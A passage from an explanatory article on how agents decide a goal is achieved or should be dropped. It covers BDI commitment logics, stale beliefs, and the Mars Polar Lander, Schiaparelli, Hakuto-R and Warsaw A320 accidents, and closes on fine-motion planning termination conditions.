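Missed completions are common too. The agent that Liu and colleagues trained on images alone often went past its goal after reaching it, and in 536 of 3,000 episodes it reached the goal but ran out of steps without ever stopping. A more sensitive detector doesn't necessarily help. Two of the models they tried, GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3-VL-4B, detected visible goals more often than the team's own perception model but led to fewer successes, because they also detected more objects that weren't there. A good enough detector can ease the trade-off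 between missed goals and false detections. GPT-6 Astra detected even more of the visible goals and did better overall, though it took about nine times as long per step.

How much evidence to demand depends on what each error costs. Say that leaving a person behind costs 1,000 units and a sweep costs 20, which is wasted if the building is empty. Only the ratio matters. With the original sensor, which has a 10 percent miss rate and no false alarms, the expected costs are:

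| Evidence so far | Leave now | Sweep once more, then leave |
|---|---|---|
| One clean sweep (9.1 percent chance of a person) | 90.9 | 20 + 9.1 = 29.1 |
| Two independent clean sweeps (1.0 percent) | 9.9 | 20 + 1.0 = 21.0 |

The robot should sweep twice and then leave. Another sweep is worthwhile as long as the chance that someone is there exceeds 20/(0.9 × 1,000), or about 2.2 percent. If the robot were looking for equipment worth 100 units, the threshold would be 22 percent, and one sweep that found nothing would be enough.

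These figures assume that the misses in each sweep are independent. If rubble causes them all, a second identical sweep raises the expected cost from 90.9 to 110.9, because it adds a cost of 20 and gives the robot no new information. A different kind of sensor that misses only 10 percent of the people the first one missed would lower the expected cost to 69.1, even if using it cost 60, three times as much as the second sweep.

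A stopping rule can also use the chance that more searching will succeed. In *Optimal Distributed Searching in the Plane with and without Uncertainty* (2014), the search ends when the probability of finding the target falls below a threshold, and the searchers treat the target as "irretrievably lost". Stopping then is reasonable, but the target may still be there. When rubble blocks the view, the next sweep has almost no chance of finding anyone, even though there is still a 9 percent chance that someone is there. A robot that stops for this reason should report that it found nobody and list the places it couldn't see into, so that the rescuers know where to send a dog or a digger.

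## What if the goal is met and the world then changes?

An agent can correctly conclude that its goal is achieved, only for the conclusion to become false minutes later. Someone may crawl into a building after a search robot has correctly reported it empty, or a satellite may drift after correctly detecting that it had reached its position. By then the agent has usually dropped the goal and stopped checking.

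### When an agent may drop a goal

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, set out in 1990 the conditions under which an agent may drop a goal. An agent with what they call a persistent goal has chosen to bring about a state φ and believes that φ does not hold yet. It does not give up this choice until

B(φ) ∨ B(□¬φ)

that is, until it believes either that φ holds or that φ never will.

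Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, distinguish three strengths of commitment. They treat the future as branching, so that something is "inevitable" if it is true on every possible future and "optional" if it is true on at least one. In their formulas, I(p) means that the agent intends p, G(p) means that it has p as a goal, and p U q means that p holds until q does, or forever if q never does. Each kind of commitment has the form

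I(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable (I(inevitable ◇φ) U exit)

which means that an agent intending φ to come about keeps that intention at least until the exit condition holds. Only the exit condition differs:

| Commitment | Exit condition | The lifting robot, trying to free a person |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | B(φ) | Stops only when it believes the person is free |
| Single-minded | B(φ) ∨ ¬B(optional ◇φ) | May also stop at a slab that it believes it cannot move |
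| Open-minded | B(φ) ∨ ¬G(optional ◇φ) | May also stop if it no longer has freeing the person as a goal, for instance because rescuers have sent it elsewhere |

Single-minded commitment is close to Cohen and Levesque's persistent goal but a little easier to drop. If the robot starts out confident and then becomes unsure whether it can move the slab, a single-minded robot may stop because it no longer believes that success is possible. A robot with a persistent goal must carry on because it doesn't yet believe that success is impossible.

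Rao and Georgeff also assume that no intention lasts forever. Since a blindly committed agent drops an intention only when it believes it has succeeded, it must eventually come to believe this. A real robot facing an immovable slab won't come to believe it just because an axiom requires it. The result describes an ideal agent, and it guarantees only the agent's belief in success. To guarantee success itself, Rao and Georgeff add the axiom B(φ) → φ, which says that the agent's beliefs are true, but they acknowledge that real agents often can't satisfy it.

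All the exit conditions include B(φ), but none requires φ to be true, so one false percept can end the pursuit for good. For example, a satellite on its way to its assigned position might get a faulty reading that it has already arrived. It then adds the belief that it is in position and drops the goal of getting there. Even if the next reading is correct, the satellite no longer has a goal that would make it continue. A false reading that it has not arrived, by contrast, would only delay it until the next correct reading.

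One false indication of success is enough to stop the agent, so the risk of stopping early grows with the number of checks. If each check has a 1 percent chance of wrongly indicating success and the errors are independent, an agent that checks 100 times has a 63 percent chance of stopping early (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Reducing that to about 1 percent would require an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 per check. A single-minded agent can also stop early if a false percept makes it think the goal is out of reach.

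### The Little Nell problem

An agent can also drop a goal too early because it expects to succeed. In *The little nell problem*, Thomason (2018) credits Drew McDermott with formulating this problem in 1982. A villain has tied Nell to a railway track, and Dudley forms a plan to rescue her. He believes his plan will work, so he believes Nell will be safe. He therefore sees no need to rescue her and drops the plan.

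Dudley's rule is to give up an intention when he believes its goal will come about, written B(◇φ). The rule is sensible in some cases. If railway workers were already untying Nell, he could reasonably leave them to it.

One reply is to let the agent drop the goal only when it believes that φ holds now. Cohen and Levesque's condition and all three of Rao and Georgeff's use B(φ) this way, so Dudley can't drop the goal just because he is confident about the future. The drawback is that a blindly committed Dudley would also keep running towards the track while the railway workers untied Nell.

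Rao and Georgeff reply that Dudley's belief is conditional. In their logic, an agent with a goal must believe that some possible future leads to it, but need not believe that the actual future will. Dudley can work out that he will save Nell if he carries out his intended actions and keeps his relevant beliefs while doing so, and that he may fail if he does something else. His confidence therefore gives him no reason to stop. A sensible test for dropping a goal early is whether it would still be achieved if the agent did nothing more. The goal of saving Nell passes this test in the case of the railway workers, but not when it depends on Dudley's own plan.

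The BDI programs described so far don't predict their own success, so they don't fall into Dudley's trap directly. But a programmer can recreate the trap by recording an action's expected result as a present fact, as the search robot's program does when it adds "at B" before the robot has moved.

### Beliefs that go out of date

A stale belief was true when the agent formed it but has since become false without the agent noticing. Even perfect sensors don't prevent this. If a survivor crawls into a square that the search robot has already marked empty, the robot correctly finds nobody in the remaining squares and leaves. None of its printed plans deletes an "empty" mark, so it never goes back.

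This is why Dennis and colleagues had to assume that the person stays still in order to prove that the robot eventually finds them. If the person moved, the two might never be in the same square at the same time.

A stale belief can also keep an agent working. If the survivor moves after the search robot has reported their position, the lifting robot clears rubble from the wrong square and then tries to lift a person who isn't there. Its program makes it keep trying until it believes it is holding them, which never happens.

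The satellite program has a subtler fault. Its abstraction engine calculates the distance to the assigned place only while the satellite doesn't believe that it is close. A separate plan withdraws that belief if the calculation shows that the satellite is too far away, but the engine stops calculating once the satellite has the belief. Both plans also require a record of where the satellite is heading, which the satellite deletes when it starts to hold its position.

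The control system keeps correcting the satellite's position, so a small push may do no harm. But if the correction fails, the reasoning component still believes that the satellite is in place. Dennis and colleagues suggest that proving the sensors correct would let them extend their result from the satellite's belief that it has arrived to its actual arrival. That proof would not cover what happens afterwards, because the printed program stops using the sensors to check the satellite's position once it arrives.

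The satellites' leader is even more exposed, because it has no sensors. It relies on a stored message that each satellite sends when it first believes it is holding its position. The only printed plan for deleting these messages is part of the clean-up after a formation.

A satellite can also report that it has aborted. But in Dennis and colleagues' simplified listing, the leader's plan for handling that report applies only if the leader does not already believe the satellite is holding its position. If a thruster fails after the satellite has reported success, this plan leaves the old belief in place. The full program has more failure-handling code, which may fix this.

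Programmers easily overlook cases like this. Dennis and colleagues tested their satellite program in simulation and on hardware. Model checking then showed that the program also needed a plan for when a thruster breaks again after the satellite has repaired it. They added a plan that deletes the belief "fixed" and aborts the manoeuvre.

### How often to look again

An agent that reconsiders its goals more often catches more stale beliefs but spends more time reconsidering. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, studied this trade-off in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent earns points by reaching holes that appear and disappear. They compared bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. They varied how fast the world changed and measured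 each agent's score as a share of the points it could have earned.

Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones spent time reconsidering plans they rarely changed. When the world changed fast, cautious agents tended to do better, because the bold ones kept heading for holes that had already disappeared.

A simple calculation, separate from the experiments, shows how this can happen. Assume that there is always a hole ten moves away and that each move takes one unit of time. The bold agent thinks once per hole. The cautious agent thinks before every move and chooses another hole if the first has gone. The last two columns give the expected number of holes that each agent reaches in 100 units of time:

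| Time needed to think | Chance per unit of time that a hole disappears | Bold agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 percent | 8.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.1 | 10 percent | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1 percent | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 10 percent | 2.9 | 1.3 |

When thinking is quick, the cautious agent does better than the bold one in the fast-changing world. When thinking takes as long as moving, the cautious agent needs nearly twice as long to reach each hole, and the bold agent does better at both rates of change. A designer choosing how often an agent should reconsider therefore has to account for how long thinking takes as well as how fast the world changes.

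In Tileworld, a hole disappears once the agent reaches it, so the agent has no reason to check it again. But a satellite flying in formation has to keep checking its position after reaching it.

### Taking the goal up again

Dennis and colleagues' cruise-control agent shows how an agent can recover a goal that it has dropped. Its achievement goal is to drive at the speed limit, which it pursues as follows:

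1. If the agent believes that accelerating is safe and that the driver isn't using either pedal, it accelerates, waits and checks the goal again.
2. When the abstraction engine adds the belief "at speed limit", the agent drops the goal and commands the car to hold its speed.
3. If the speed later falls below the limit, the abstraction engine withdraws the belief.
4. The withdrawal triggers a plan that adopts the goal again, unless the agent already has it.

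This works because the abstraction engine keeps comparing speed readings with the limit after the goal is achieved. The same re-adoption plan would not help the satellite, which never rechecks its belief that it is close, or the search robot, which gets no readings from the squares it has left.

The cruise-control program adds the belief when the speed is above the limit and withdraws it when the speed is below, with no gap between the two thresholds. If the car's speed hovers around the limit, the program could drop and re-adopt its goal every few seconds. Engineers usually fix this by separating the thresholds, for example by withdrawing the belief only when the car is 2 miles per hour below the limit.

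An agent with a maintenance goal doesn't need to re-adopt the goal when the world changes. *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022) describes a maintenance goal as one to keep some condition true indefinitely. The agent monitors the condition, tries to prevent it from becoming false and acts to restore it if it does. The paper's example is a Mars rover that must always have enough charge to return to its base.

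Harland and colleagues also want the agent to predict when pursuing its other goals would break such a condition. If the rover has 60 percent charge, needs 35 percent to get home and is considering an experiment that would use 30 percent, it can calculate beforehand that the experiment would leave it 5 points short. They argue that it should then suspend or abandon the experiment.

The satellite's goal is called "maintaining" a position, but Dennis and colleagues programmed it as an achievement goal, so it ends as soon as the satellite has commanded its control system to hold the position. A true maintenance goal would remain in force, but whether the agent acted on it would still depend on what the agent believed. A rover that wrongly believes its battery is full still has the goal of keeping the battery charged, but has no reason to recharge it.

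The world can also change in the agent's favour. For example, neighbours might free a survivor while the lifting robot is still on its way. In *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning*, Sardina and Padgham designed the language CANPLAN2 so that an agent notices unplanned success and failure. After each plan step, the agent takes in all waiting sensor updates, then drops any goal whose success or failure condition follows from its beliefs. Sardina and Padgham prove that if an agent starts with no goals it believes achieved or impossible, it will have no such goals at the end of any later cycle. Two earlier versions of the language lacked this guarantee, and their agents sometimes kept pursuing goals they had already achieved.

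CANPLAN2 can also restore a goal if the programmer writes a rule for it. In one example, a robot that believes a room is dirty, and is not busy, adopts the goal of having it clean. The robot can drop that goal once the room is clean and adopt it again when someone makes a mess. But because the agent checks its goals constantly, a false percept in any cycle can end one. A rule like the robot's reduces the harm, because a later, correct percept of dirt restores the goal.

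In *Verifying BDI Agents in Dynamic Environments*, Archibald, Calder and colleagues take the more drastic step of replacing all the agent's beliefs on every cycle with what it currently perceives. An action changes the modelled environment but not the agent's beliefs, so the agent doesn't believe the action worked until it senses the result. If someone undoes the result before the agent senses it, the agent never forms the false belief that the result still holds.

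One example is a drone that patrols an area, returns to base when it finds something, and should park in harsh weather. In the first design, detecting an object ended the patrol goal, and the drone then flew home in a single action, even in harsh weather. In the corrected design, the patrol goal also requires the weather not to be harsh, and flying home is a separate goal that the drone can interrupt to park.

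The method suits an agent that can sense everything relevant at once, and Archibald and colleagues say it doesn't yet support partial observability. The search robot would forget that a square was empty as soon as it moved to the next one, so it could never conclude that the whole area was empty.

An agent that must remember what it can no longer see can instead record when it formed each belief. It then relies on a belief formed at time t only while

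now − t ≤ T

where T is the greatest age the designer allows. The right value depends on how fast the world changes, and for a moving vehicle it also depends on how far the vehicle can travel after a reading. If a square marked empty has a 1 percent chance per minute of becoming occupied, the mark has about a 90 percent chance of still being true after 10 minutes and a 74 percent chance after 30.

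An age limit can cause missed completions. Suppose the search robot takes 2 minutes per square and its marks expire after 10 minutes. When it finishes the ninth square, its first mark is 16 minutes old. It never has nine valid marks at once, so it keeps searching even if the building is empty. Two robots that share the squares could finish in 10 minutes, when their oldest marks would be 8 minutes old.

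The designer could require each satellite to repeat its message every 10 seconds and make the leader withdraw its belief after 30 seconds of silence. This would catch a satellite that had failed too badly to report anything. A radio fault would also make the leader withdraw a belief that was still true, but the leader could then ask the satellite for its position. Under the present program, the leader has no reason to ask, even when the last message is old.

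## What has happened when spacecraft misjudged whether they had landed?

A spacecraft landing on Mars has to decide for itself when to switch off its engines, because a command from Earth takes minutes to arrive. Two Mars landers, in 1999 and 2016, and a Moon lander in 2023 crashed, apparently because their software misjudged where the ground was. Each stored a value, such as an altitude or a record of touchdown, and acted on it as true, so the value worked as a belief even though none of the craft was a BDI agent.

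### Mars Polar Lander, 1999

NASA's Mars Polar Lander arrived at Mars on 3 December 1999, and nobody heard from it again. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, appointed a review board of its own staff and outsiders. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) concludes that the software probably shut down the engines while the lander was still 40 metres up, because it acted on a false touchdown signal it had stored about a minute before.

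Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor that signalled when the leg touched the ground. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row. It could act on that record only once the radar had measured an altitude of 40 metres. A touchdown recorded for one leg was enough to stop the engines, because the lander might tip over if they ran for more than 50 milliseconds after contact.

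The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, while the lander hung from its parachute. The jolt could make a sensor signal contact for a moment. For a leg where this happened, the software would have gone through these states:

| Moment | Sensor reading | Stored record | Engine shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the legs unfold | No contact | No touchdown | Blocked |
| The leg unfolds and jolts the sensor | Contact, for 20 milliseconds or more | Touchdown | Blocked |
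| The jolt ends | No contact | Touchdown | Blocked |
| The radar measures 40 metres | No contact | Touchdown | Allowed, so the engines stop |

The software tested the sensors at 40 metres and ignored any that were already signalling contact, since those had to be faulty. The test checked only the current reading, so the jolted sensor, which had returned to normal by then, passed even though the stored record still contained the error. A sensor stuck permanently on would have done less harm, because the software would have excluded it.

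The program lacked one line that would have reset the record to "no touchdown" at each reading, so the record could change from no to yes but never back. The search robot's belief "leave" works the same way.

JPL estimates that the lander was falling at about 13 metres per second when its engines stopped, and that it hit the ground at 20 to 22 metres per second. The landing plan, described in NASA's *Mars Polar Lander*, was for the craft to cover the last few metres at a steady speed of about 2.4 metres per second.

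JPL had to infer all this because the project, to save money, had given the lander no way to send data during its descent. The flaw in the code is certain, but whether it caused the crash depends on how long the jolt lasted. A signal always covers two readings if it lasts 20 milliseconds or more, and never does if it lasts less than 10. Engineers twice unfolded the legs of a lander built for a 2001 mission, in a chamber at Martian temperatures. The signals lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in the first test and 16, 12 and 25 in the second, so each time at least one leg would have stopped the engines.

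JPL calls the evidence compelling but lists six other plausible causes, including a micrometeoroid hole in the heat shield and ground too rough to land on. The lander may have failed before the flaw could affect it.

Engineers missed several chances to find the flaw. The requirements for the whole lander prohibited the software from using the touchdown sensors until the lander was close to the ground, but they didn't mention the jolt, and the more detailed software requirements left the rule out. A leg test on 16 June 1997 revealed the brief signals, but the engineers who reviewed the touchdown code two weeks later didn't know about them, and the engineer responsible for the sensors wasn't at the review.

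In June 1998 a team unfolded the legs with the flight software running, which might well have exposed the problem, but wrongly wired sensors hid it. Technicians fixed the wiring and pushed up on the footpads to check that the sensors worked, but nobody unfolded the legs again. Before the landing, a team of more than 50 specialists listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible failure, but they were satisfied that it was under control after the lander's builder, Lockheed Martin, described the software. A test engineer working on the 2001 lander discovered the problem by accident. The engineer pressed the touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised when the engines later shut down.

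JPL recommended that test teams try decision logic with brief and spurious signals, repeat any test whose set-up turned out to be wrong, and include sensor specialists in code reviews. It also recommended that future landers send data during descent. The 2001 project added the missing line of code. Comparing the stored record with the altitude would also have caught the error, because a lander that has just measured an altitude of 40 metres can't be on the ground.

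Requiring more readings would have been harder. In tests on the original legs and an engineering copy, the average false signal lasted up to 33 milliseconds. Five consecutive readings span 40 milliseconds, so a signal that short could not produce them. But collecting five readings after a real touchdown could take 50 milliseconds, which was all the time the lander had.

### Schiaparelli, 2016

The European Space Agency (ESA) built Schiaparelli to try out a landing on Mars. It sent data throughout its descent on 19 October 2016, so the investigators had measurements to work from, which JPL did not. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *ExoMars 2016*, sets out what ESA's inquiry board found:

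1. At 14:45:23 the craft triggered its parachute, which opened and made it swing faster than its motion sensor could measure.
2. The sensor raised a flag to show that it had reached its maximum. While the flag was up, the navigation software assumed that the craft was turning steadily at that maximum rate, although it was really swinging to and fro. This left the estimate of its orientation wrong by about 165 degrees, which is nearly upside down.
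3. At 14:46:19 the radar altimeter came on and measured the distance to the ground correctly.
4. The radar measurements disagreed with the motion sensor's for more than five seconds. The software then used the radar anyway, because the craft couldn't land without it, and calculated an altitude below the ground.
5. At 14:46:49 the craft dropped its parachute and back shell, as it should at low altitude.
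6. Two seconds later it fired its thrusters, and three seconds after that it switched them off. It was about 3.7 kilometres up.
7. It fell for about 34 seconds and hit the ground at roughly 150 metres per second.

Schiaparelli's thrusters should have fired for 30 seconds, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*. The lander also switched on the systems meant for use on the ground while it was still in the air.

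The impossible altitude came from ordinary trigonometry. Radar measures distance along the direction in which it points, so the software had to correct for tilt:

altitude = r cos θ

Here r is the measured distance and θ is the angle between the radar beam and straight down. For a craft pointing straight down, θ is 0, cos θ is 1 and the altitude equals the distance. If θ is wrongly set to 165 degrees, cos θ is about −0.97, so a true altitude of 3.7 kilometres is calculated as about −3.6 kilometres.

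The test for stopping the thrusters combined altitude with vertical speed into a measure of energy, and the thrusters stopped when this fell below a set level. For each kilogram of the craft, the energy is

gh + v²/2

where g is Martian gravity (about 3.7 metres per second squared), h the altitude and v the speed. With h at −3,600 metres, the first term is about −13,000 joules. The craft would have needed to fall at more than 160 metres per second just to bring the total up to zero. It wasn't going that fast even when it crashed.

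Both tests checked only whether a number was low enough, so an impossibly low number would pass. If the software had also required the altitude to be above zero, it would not have dropped the parachute at that point.

The orientation error grew for as long as the flag stayed set. The engineers expected this to last 15 milliseconds, but nobody had measured it when the sensor was delivered. Lakdawalla (2016) quotes an ESA statement that the saturation lasted about one second. If the error grew evenly over that second, it would have reached only about 2.5 degrees after 15 milliseconds. Tolker-Nielsen reports the board's view that the landing would then probably have succeeded, and that the other weaknesses would probably have gone unnoticed.

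One of those weaknesses was the parachute model, which greatly underestimated the swinging. Even so, simulations before the flight had shown that rotation rates above 150 degrees per second were possible. Nobody followed this up with a worst-case analysis, and the team didn't treat a saturated sensor as a hazard. The software met its specification, so testing it against that specification wouldn't have revealed the danger.

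The radar echoes were good evidence that the craft's estimated orientation was wrong. According to the estimate, the radar was pointing at the sky, but it was receiving echoes from the ground. The designers had planned only for a faulty radar, and the software treated the estimated orientation as correct.

The board recommended plausibility checks for future landers. Altitude can't be negative, and it can't drop from 3.7 kilometres to a negative value in one second. The software should also check the craft's orientation and compare its measurements with the timeline planned before the flight.

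A check that rejected the negative altitude would not have been enough by itself, because Schiaparelli would have stayed on its parachute without the thruster braking it needed to land. The board therefore also asked for backup modes. It thought the craft could have landed even after the orientation error, for instance by using the radar to work out which way was down.

### Hakuto-R Mission 1, 2023

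The main account of the loss of Hakuto-R Mission 1, a Moon lander, is a press release by ispace (2023), the Tokyo company that built it. The lander began its descent from about 100 kilometres on 26 April 2023, Japanese time. As it approached the landing site, it flew over a cliff about 3 kilometres high, and the altitude its sensors measured rose sharply. Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, identifies the cliff as the rim of the Atlas crater and notes that the laser rangefinder had measured it correctly.

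The new measurement differed from the software's own altitude estimate by much more than the designers had expected. A filter therefore treated the measurement as a sensor fault and blocked the sensor's altitude data from then on. ispace had included the filter so that a broken altimeter couldn't disrupt the landing.

The lander relied on the estimate for the rest of its descent. It slowed to less than 1 metre per second, upright, as planned, and estimated its altitude as zero when it was about 5 kilometres up. At that speed the remaining descent would have taken more than 80 minutes. The lander kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then it fell.

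Unlike the two Mars landers, this one did not switch its engines off early. The damage came sooner, when its wrong altitude estimate made it complete its braking at the wrong height. The final error of 5 kilometres is larger than the 3-kilometre cliff, and ispace doesn't explain the difference. The estimate may already have been off when the lander reached the cliff, or it may have drifted afterwards with no altimeter to correct it.

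ispace traces the failure partly to a change of landing site after it had completed its critical design review in February 2021. The company ran many landing simulations, but they did not adequately include the terrain along the new route. A simulated flight over the crater rim could have shown the filter rejecting a correct measurement. A comparison with a map of the terrain during the flight would have helped too, as would a rule for trusting the altimeter again. If a sensor's readings jump once and then stay steady, the jump may well be real.

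The company planned to change the software and widen its simulations. Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again* reports that the company modified the software for Mission 2 and chose the approach to the landing site more carefully. Mission 2 also crashed, so the changes have yet to contribute to a successful landing, though the crash doesn't show that they were wrong, since a lander can fail in many other ways.

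### The opposite error: Lufthansa flight 2904, 1993

An airliner's software also has to recognise a landing, because spoilers (panels that rise from the wings to destroy lift) and reverse thrust are dangerous in the air. On 14 September 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain with a strong tailwind, and its software released these systems late. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions that the software required:

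| System | What had to be true |
|---|---|
| Spoilers | Both main landing gear legs compressed, each by a load of at least 6,300 kilograms, or the wheels on both turning faster than 72 knots |
| Reverse thrust | Both main landing gear legs compressed |
| Wheel brakes | The wheels on both main landing gears turning faster than a calculated reference speed |

The crew had heard a warning of sudden wind changes and approached faster than usual, as their manual instructed. The right landing gear touched the runway 770 metres from its start. The pilot tried to brake at once, found that the brakes didn't work and asked the other pilot for help. The left landing gear came down 9 seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reverse thrust began to work only after that, and the wheel brakes took about 4 seconds more.

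The aircraft left the end of the 2,800-metre runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres beyond it. Two of the 70 people aboard died, including the pilot in the right-hand seat.

The software was not obviously wrong, since it registered both landing gears as on the ground when they were, and not before. But its definition of a landing excluded an aircraft running along a wet runway on one landing gear, even though the pilot already needed brakes. Either compression or wheel speed could trigger the spoilers, but each had to be detected on both sides, so neither condition could be met while the left wheels were in the air. The design was also circular, because spoilers put the aircraft's weight on its wheels by destroying lift, but here their deployment depended on weight on the wheels.

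The late release probably turned a very marginal landing into a crash, but the high speed, the tailwind and the late touchdown had already left no spare runway. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw gives ground speeds of 172 knots just before landing and 154 knots when the left gear touched. From that point to the end of the runway, the aircraft slowed at an average of about 1.9 metres per second squared. A rough calculation suggests that the same braking from the first contact would have stopped it at about the end of the runway.

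If one landing gear had been enough to meet the condition, the spoilers would have released sooner, but they would also have been easier to release in the air. Unlike the aircraft's designers, Mars Polar Lander's designers let any one of three legs confirm the landing, so one false signal was enough to stop the engines.

### Causes that recur

The software on all three landers checked for faulty sensors. Mars Polar Lander excluded any leg sensor that signalled contact too early, Schiaparelli compared its radar with its motion sensor, and Hakuto-R filtered out sudden jumps in altitude. The errors were in values that the software had already stored or calculated, which none of the landers checked effectively. By the time each lander acted on a wrong value, one of its sensors was giving a correct reading that contradicted it.

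On both Schiaparelli and Hakuto-R, the software detected that the altimeter disagreed with its own estimate. Schiaparelli's software accepted the altimeter reading and Hakuto-R's rejected it, but both craft crashed because the software kept using its estimate. Always relying on the altimeter therefore wouldn't have solved the problem. A disagreement between two sources doesn't show which is wrong, but a third source can help settle it, such as a terrain map or the fact that radar echoes are arriving at all.

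The engineers could also have tested the situations that caused the failures. They had already recorded the jolt in Mars Polar Lander's legs, and their simulations of Schiaparelli had produced fast rotation. The crater rim was a fixed feature of Hakuto-R's route. In each case, the information didn't reach the relevant test, or nobody acted on it.

Lack of money and time probably contributed. JPL describes a project that had to land on Mars for about half the cost of its predecessor, Mars Pathfinder, with much of the development staff working 60 hours a week. Tolker-Nielsen writes that Schiaparelli's mission was constantly short of money, which led the project to give up backup electronics, and that schedule pressure encouraged shortcuts in planning for faults. ispace mentions no such pressure, only the late change of landing site.

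The Mars landers also had little chance to correct themselves after wrongly concluding that they had landed. Mars Polar Lander's touchdown program ended as soon as it shut off the engines, and the craft would have hit the ground a little over two seconds later. Schiaparelli had 34 seconds before impact, but it had already dropped its parachute and switched to surface operations. The Airbus software had not yet concluded that the aircraft had landed, so it kept checking, and it released the spoilers and reverse thrust as soon as the left landing gear touched the runway.

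## When can a robot know that it has reached its goal?

Each of the three landers had a sensor whose reading contradicted the wrong value, so better software could have caught the mistake. In other cases, no software could catch it, because the sensors give the same readings outside the goal as inside it. *Landmark-Based Robot Navigation* (Lazanas and Latombe, 1992) distinguishes reaching a goal despite errors in movement from recognising it despite errors in sensing. A robot can reach its goal without recognising it, and may then travel straight through.

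### A peg and a hole

A robot arm on an assembly line may have to put a peg into a hole when the gap between them is smaller than the arm's positioning error. Lozano-Pérez, Mason and Taylor (1984), in *Automatic Synthesis of Fine-Motion Strategies for Robots*, proposed that a computer plan such movements from the shapes of the parts and explicit estimates of sensing and control errors. Mason (1983), in *Automatic Planning of Fine Motions*, formalized the method from a version the three had presented earlier that year and proved two theorems about it.

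Mason simplifies the geometry by shrinking the peg to a point and narrowing the hole by the same amount, so the hole's new width is the original gap between peg and hole. The point has to reach the bottom of this slot. The arm's direction may be wrong by up to 15 degrees. If the point hits a surface within 15 degrees of head-on, friction holds it there. Otherwise, it slides along the surface.

For each direction in which the robot might move, the planner works out the region from which that motion is sure to succeed:

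- Straight down, the region is the slot and a small cone above it. A point that starts outside the cone may hit the surface beside the slot and stick. If the gap is 1 millimetre, the tip of the cone is only about 1.9 millimetres above the surface.
- Down and to the left, at 30 to 60 degrees from vertical, the region is a large wedge that includes the surface to the right of the slot. A point that lands on that surface slides left and drops in.

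The planner then treats the wedge as a new goal and looks for a motion that is sure to reach it. In Mason's example, one such motion works from anywhere in the plane. The robot deliberately brings the peg down to the right of the hole, so it knows to slide the peg left. If it aimed at the hole and missed, it would not know which side the peg was on.

*An Objective-Based Framework for Motion Planning under Sensing and Control Uncertainties* (LaValle and Hutchinson, 1998) defines a preimage as the region containing all positions from which the robot is sure to halt in the goal. This region depends on whether the robot can recognize the goal as well as on how it moves. If the robot would pass through the goal without stopping, its starting position is not in the preimage.

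### The test that stops the motion

A termination condition is a test on a robot's sensor readings and memory. When the test is met, the robot concludes that it has reached its goal and stops. Mason calls this test the termination predicate and builds it from all the information the robot has: where it might have started, the direction it was told to move in, the geometry of the parts, the time and the sensor readings so far.

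Before the motion starts, the predicate lists every path that the robot could take, given its possible starting positions and control errors. Mason pictures the list as a directory with one path to a page. At each moment the predicate does the following:

1. It compares the position and velocity that each path predicts with the current readings.
2. It tears out every page whose prediction differs from the readings by more than the sensors' maximum error.
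3. It collects the present positions on the remaining pages into a set Q, which contains every place where the robot could now be.
4. It stops the motion if Q lies entirely inside the goal, that is, if Q ⊆ G.

An intermediate motion may have several acceptable goals, and Q then has to fit inside one of them. In one of Mason's problems, a robot without a position sensor comes down on a hill and must get to the top. It slides left or right after making contact, and the direction of the slide shows which side it is on and so which way to go next. A planner that considers only one intermediate goal at a time can't find this solution.

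The predicate's memory is its record of the possibilities that earlier sensor readings have ruled out. The original version of the method had no memory, because at every moment it started again with all the possibilities and used only the current readings. Mason shows the problem this can cause. Suppose two possible paths run far apart halfway through a motion and come close together near the goal. Halfway through, the sensors can tell which path the robot is on. If the predicate keeps that information, the robot can finish in one motion. Without memory, the robot can no longer tell the paths apart near the goal, and in the worst case it needs a second motion.

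Stopping as soon as possible isn't always best. In the peg problem, the robot might recognise that it is in the wedge while it is heading straight for the slot. Mason suggests that it could postpone stopping if it is sure of another chance to stop later and might reach something better in the meantime.

### What Mason proved

Mason's first theorem is that the planner is correct, meaning that any plan it finds reaches the goal. As long as the errors stay within their limits, the predicate never rules out the path the robot is actually on, so if every remaining path is now inside the goal, the robot is too. Mason extends this to a sequence of motions by induction, since each motion ends in a region from which the next is sure to succeed.

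The second theorem is that the planner finds a solution whenever one exists with a limited number of motions. Suppose that Mason's predicate never stops the robot on some run. Then at every moment, at least one path that fits all the readings so far is outside the goal. Any other test that stopped the robot on those readings might be stopping it outside the goal, so no reliable test could stop the robot on that run.

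The limit on the number of motions excludes some problems that a robot could solve. For example, a robot that has no position sensor and doesn't know whether the hole is to its left or right can sweep back and forth over an ever wider stretch. It will find the hole eventually, but nobody can say in advance how many sweeps it will need.

Mason acknowledges that this was a theoretical result. Nobody had implemented the procedure, and some of the sets it requires might not be computable. The theorems also leave open whether plans of this kind can do much useful assembly. *Rethinking synthesis of fine-motion strategies*, a report from Sandia National Laboratories, questions the approach of Lozano-Pérez and colleagues on practical grounds. It argues that a robot guided by contact forces can reliably insert and grasp parts using only the roughest details of their shape.

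### Sound and complete stopping rules

Brafman, Latombe and colleagues (1997), in *Applications of a logic of knowledge to motion planning under uncertainty*, take the motion as given and ask whether any satisfactory termination condition exists for it. They want one that is both sound and complete. A sound condition never stops the robot outside the goal, and a complete one is sure to stop it eventually. In the notation used earlier, the two requirements are:

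- Sound: □(stopped → in goal)
- Complete: ◇stopped

As with the earlier formulas about belief, either is easy to meet alone, by never stopping or by stopping at once.

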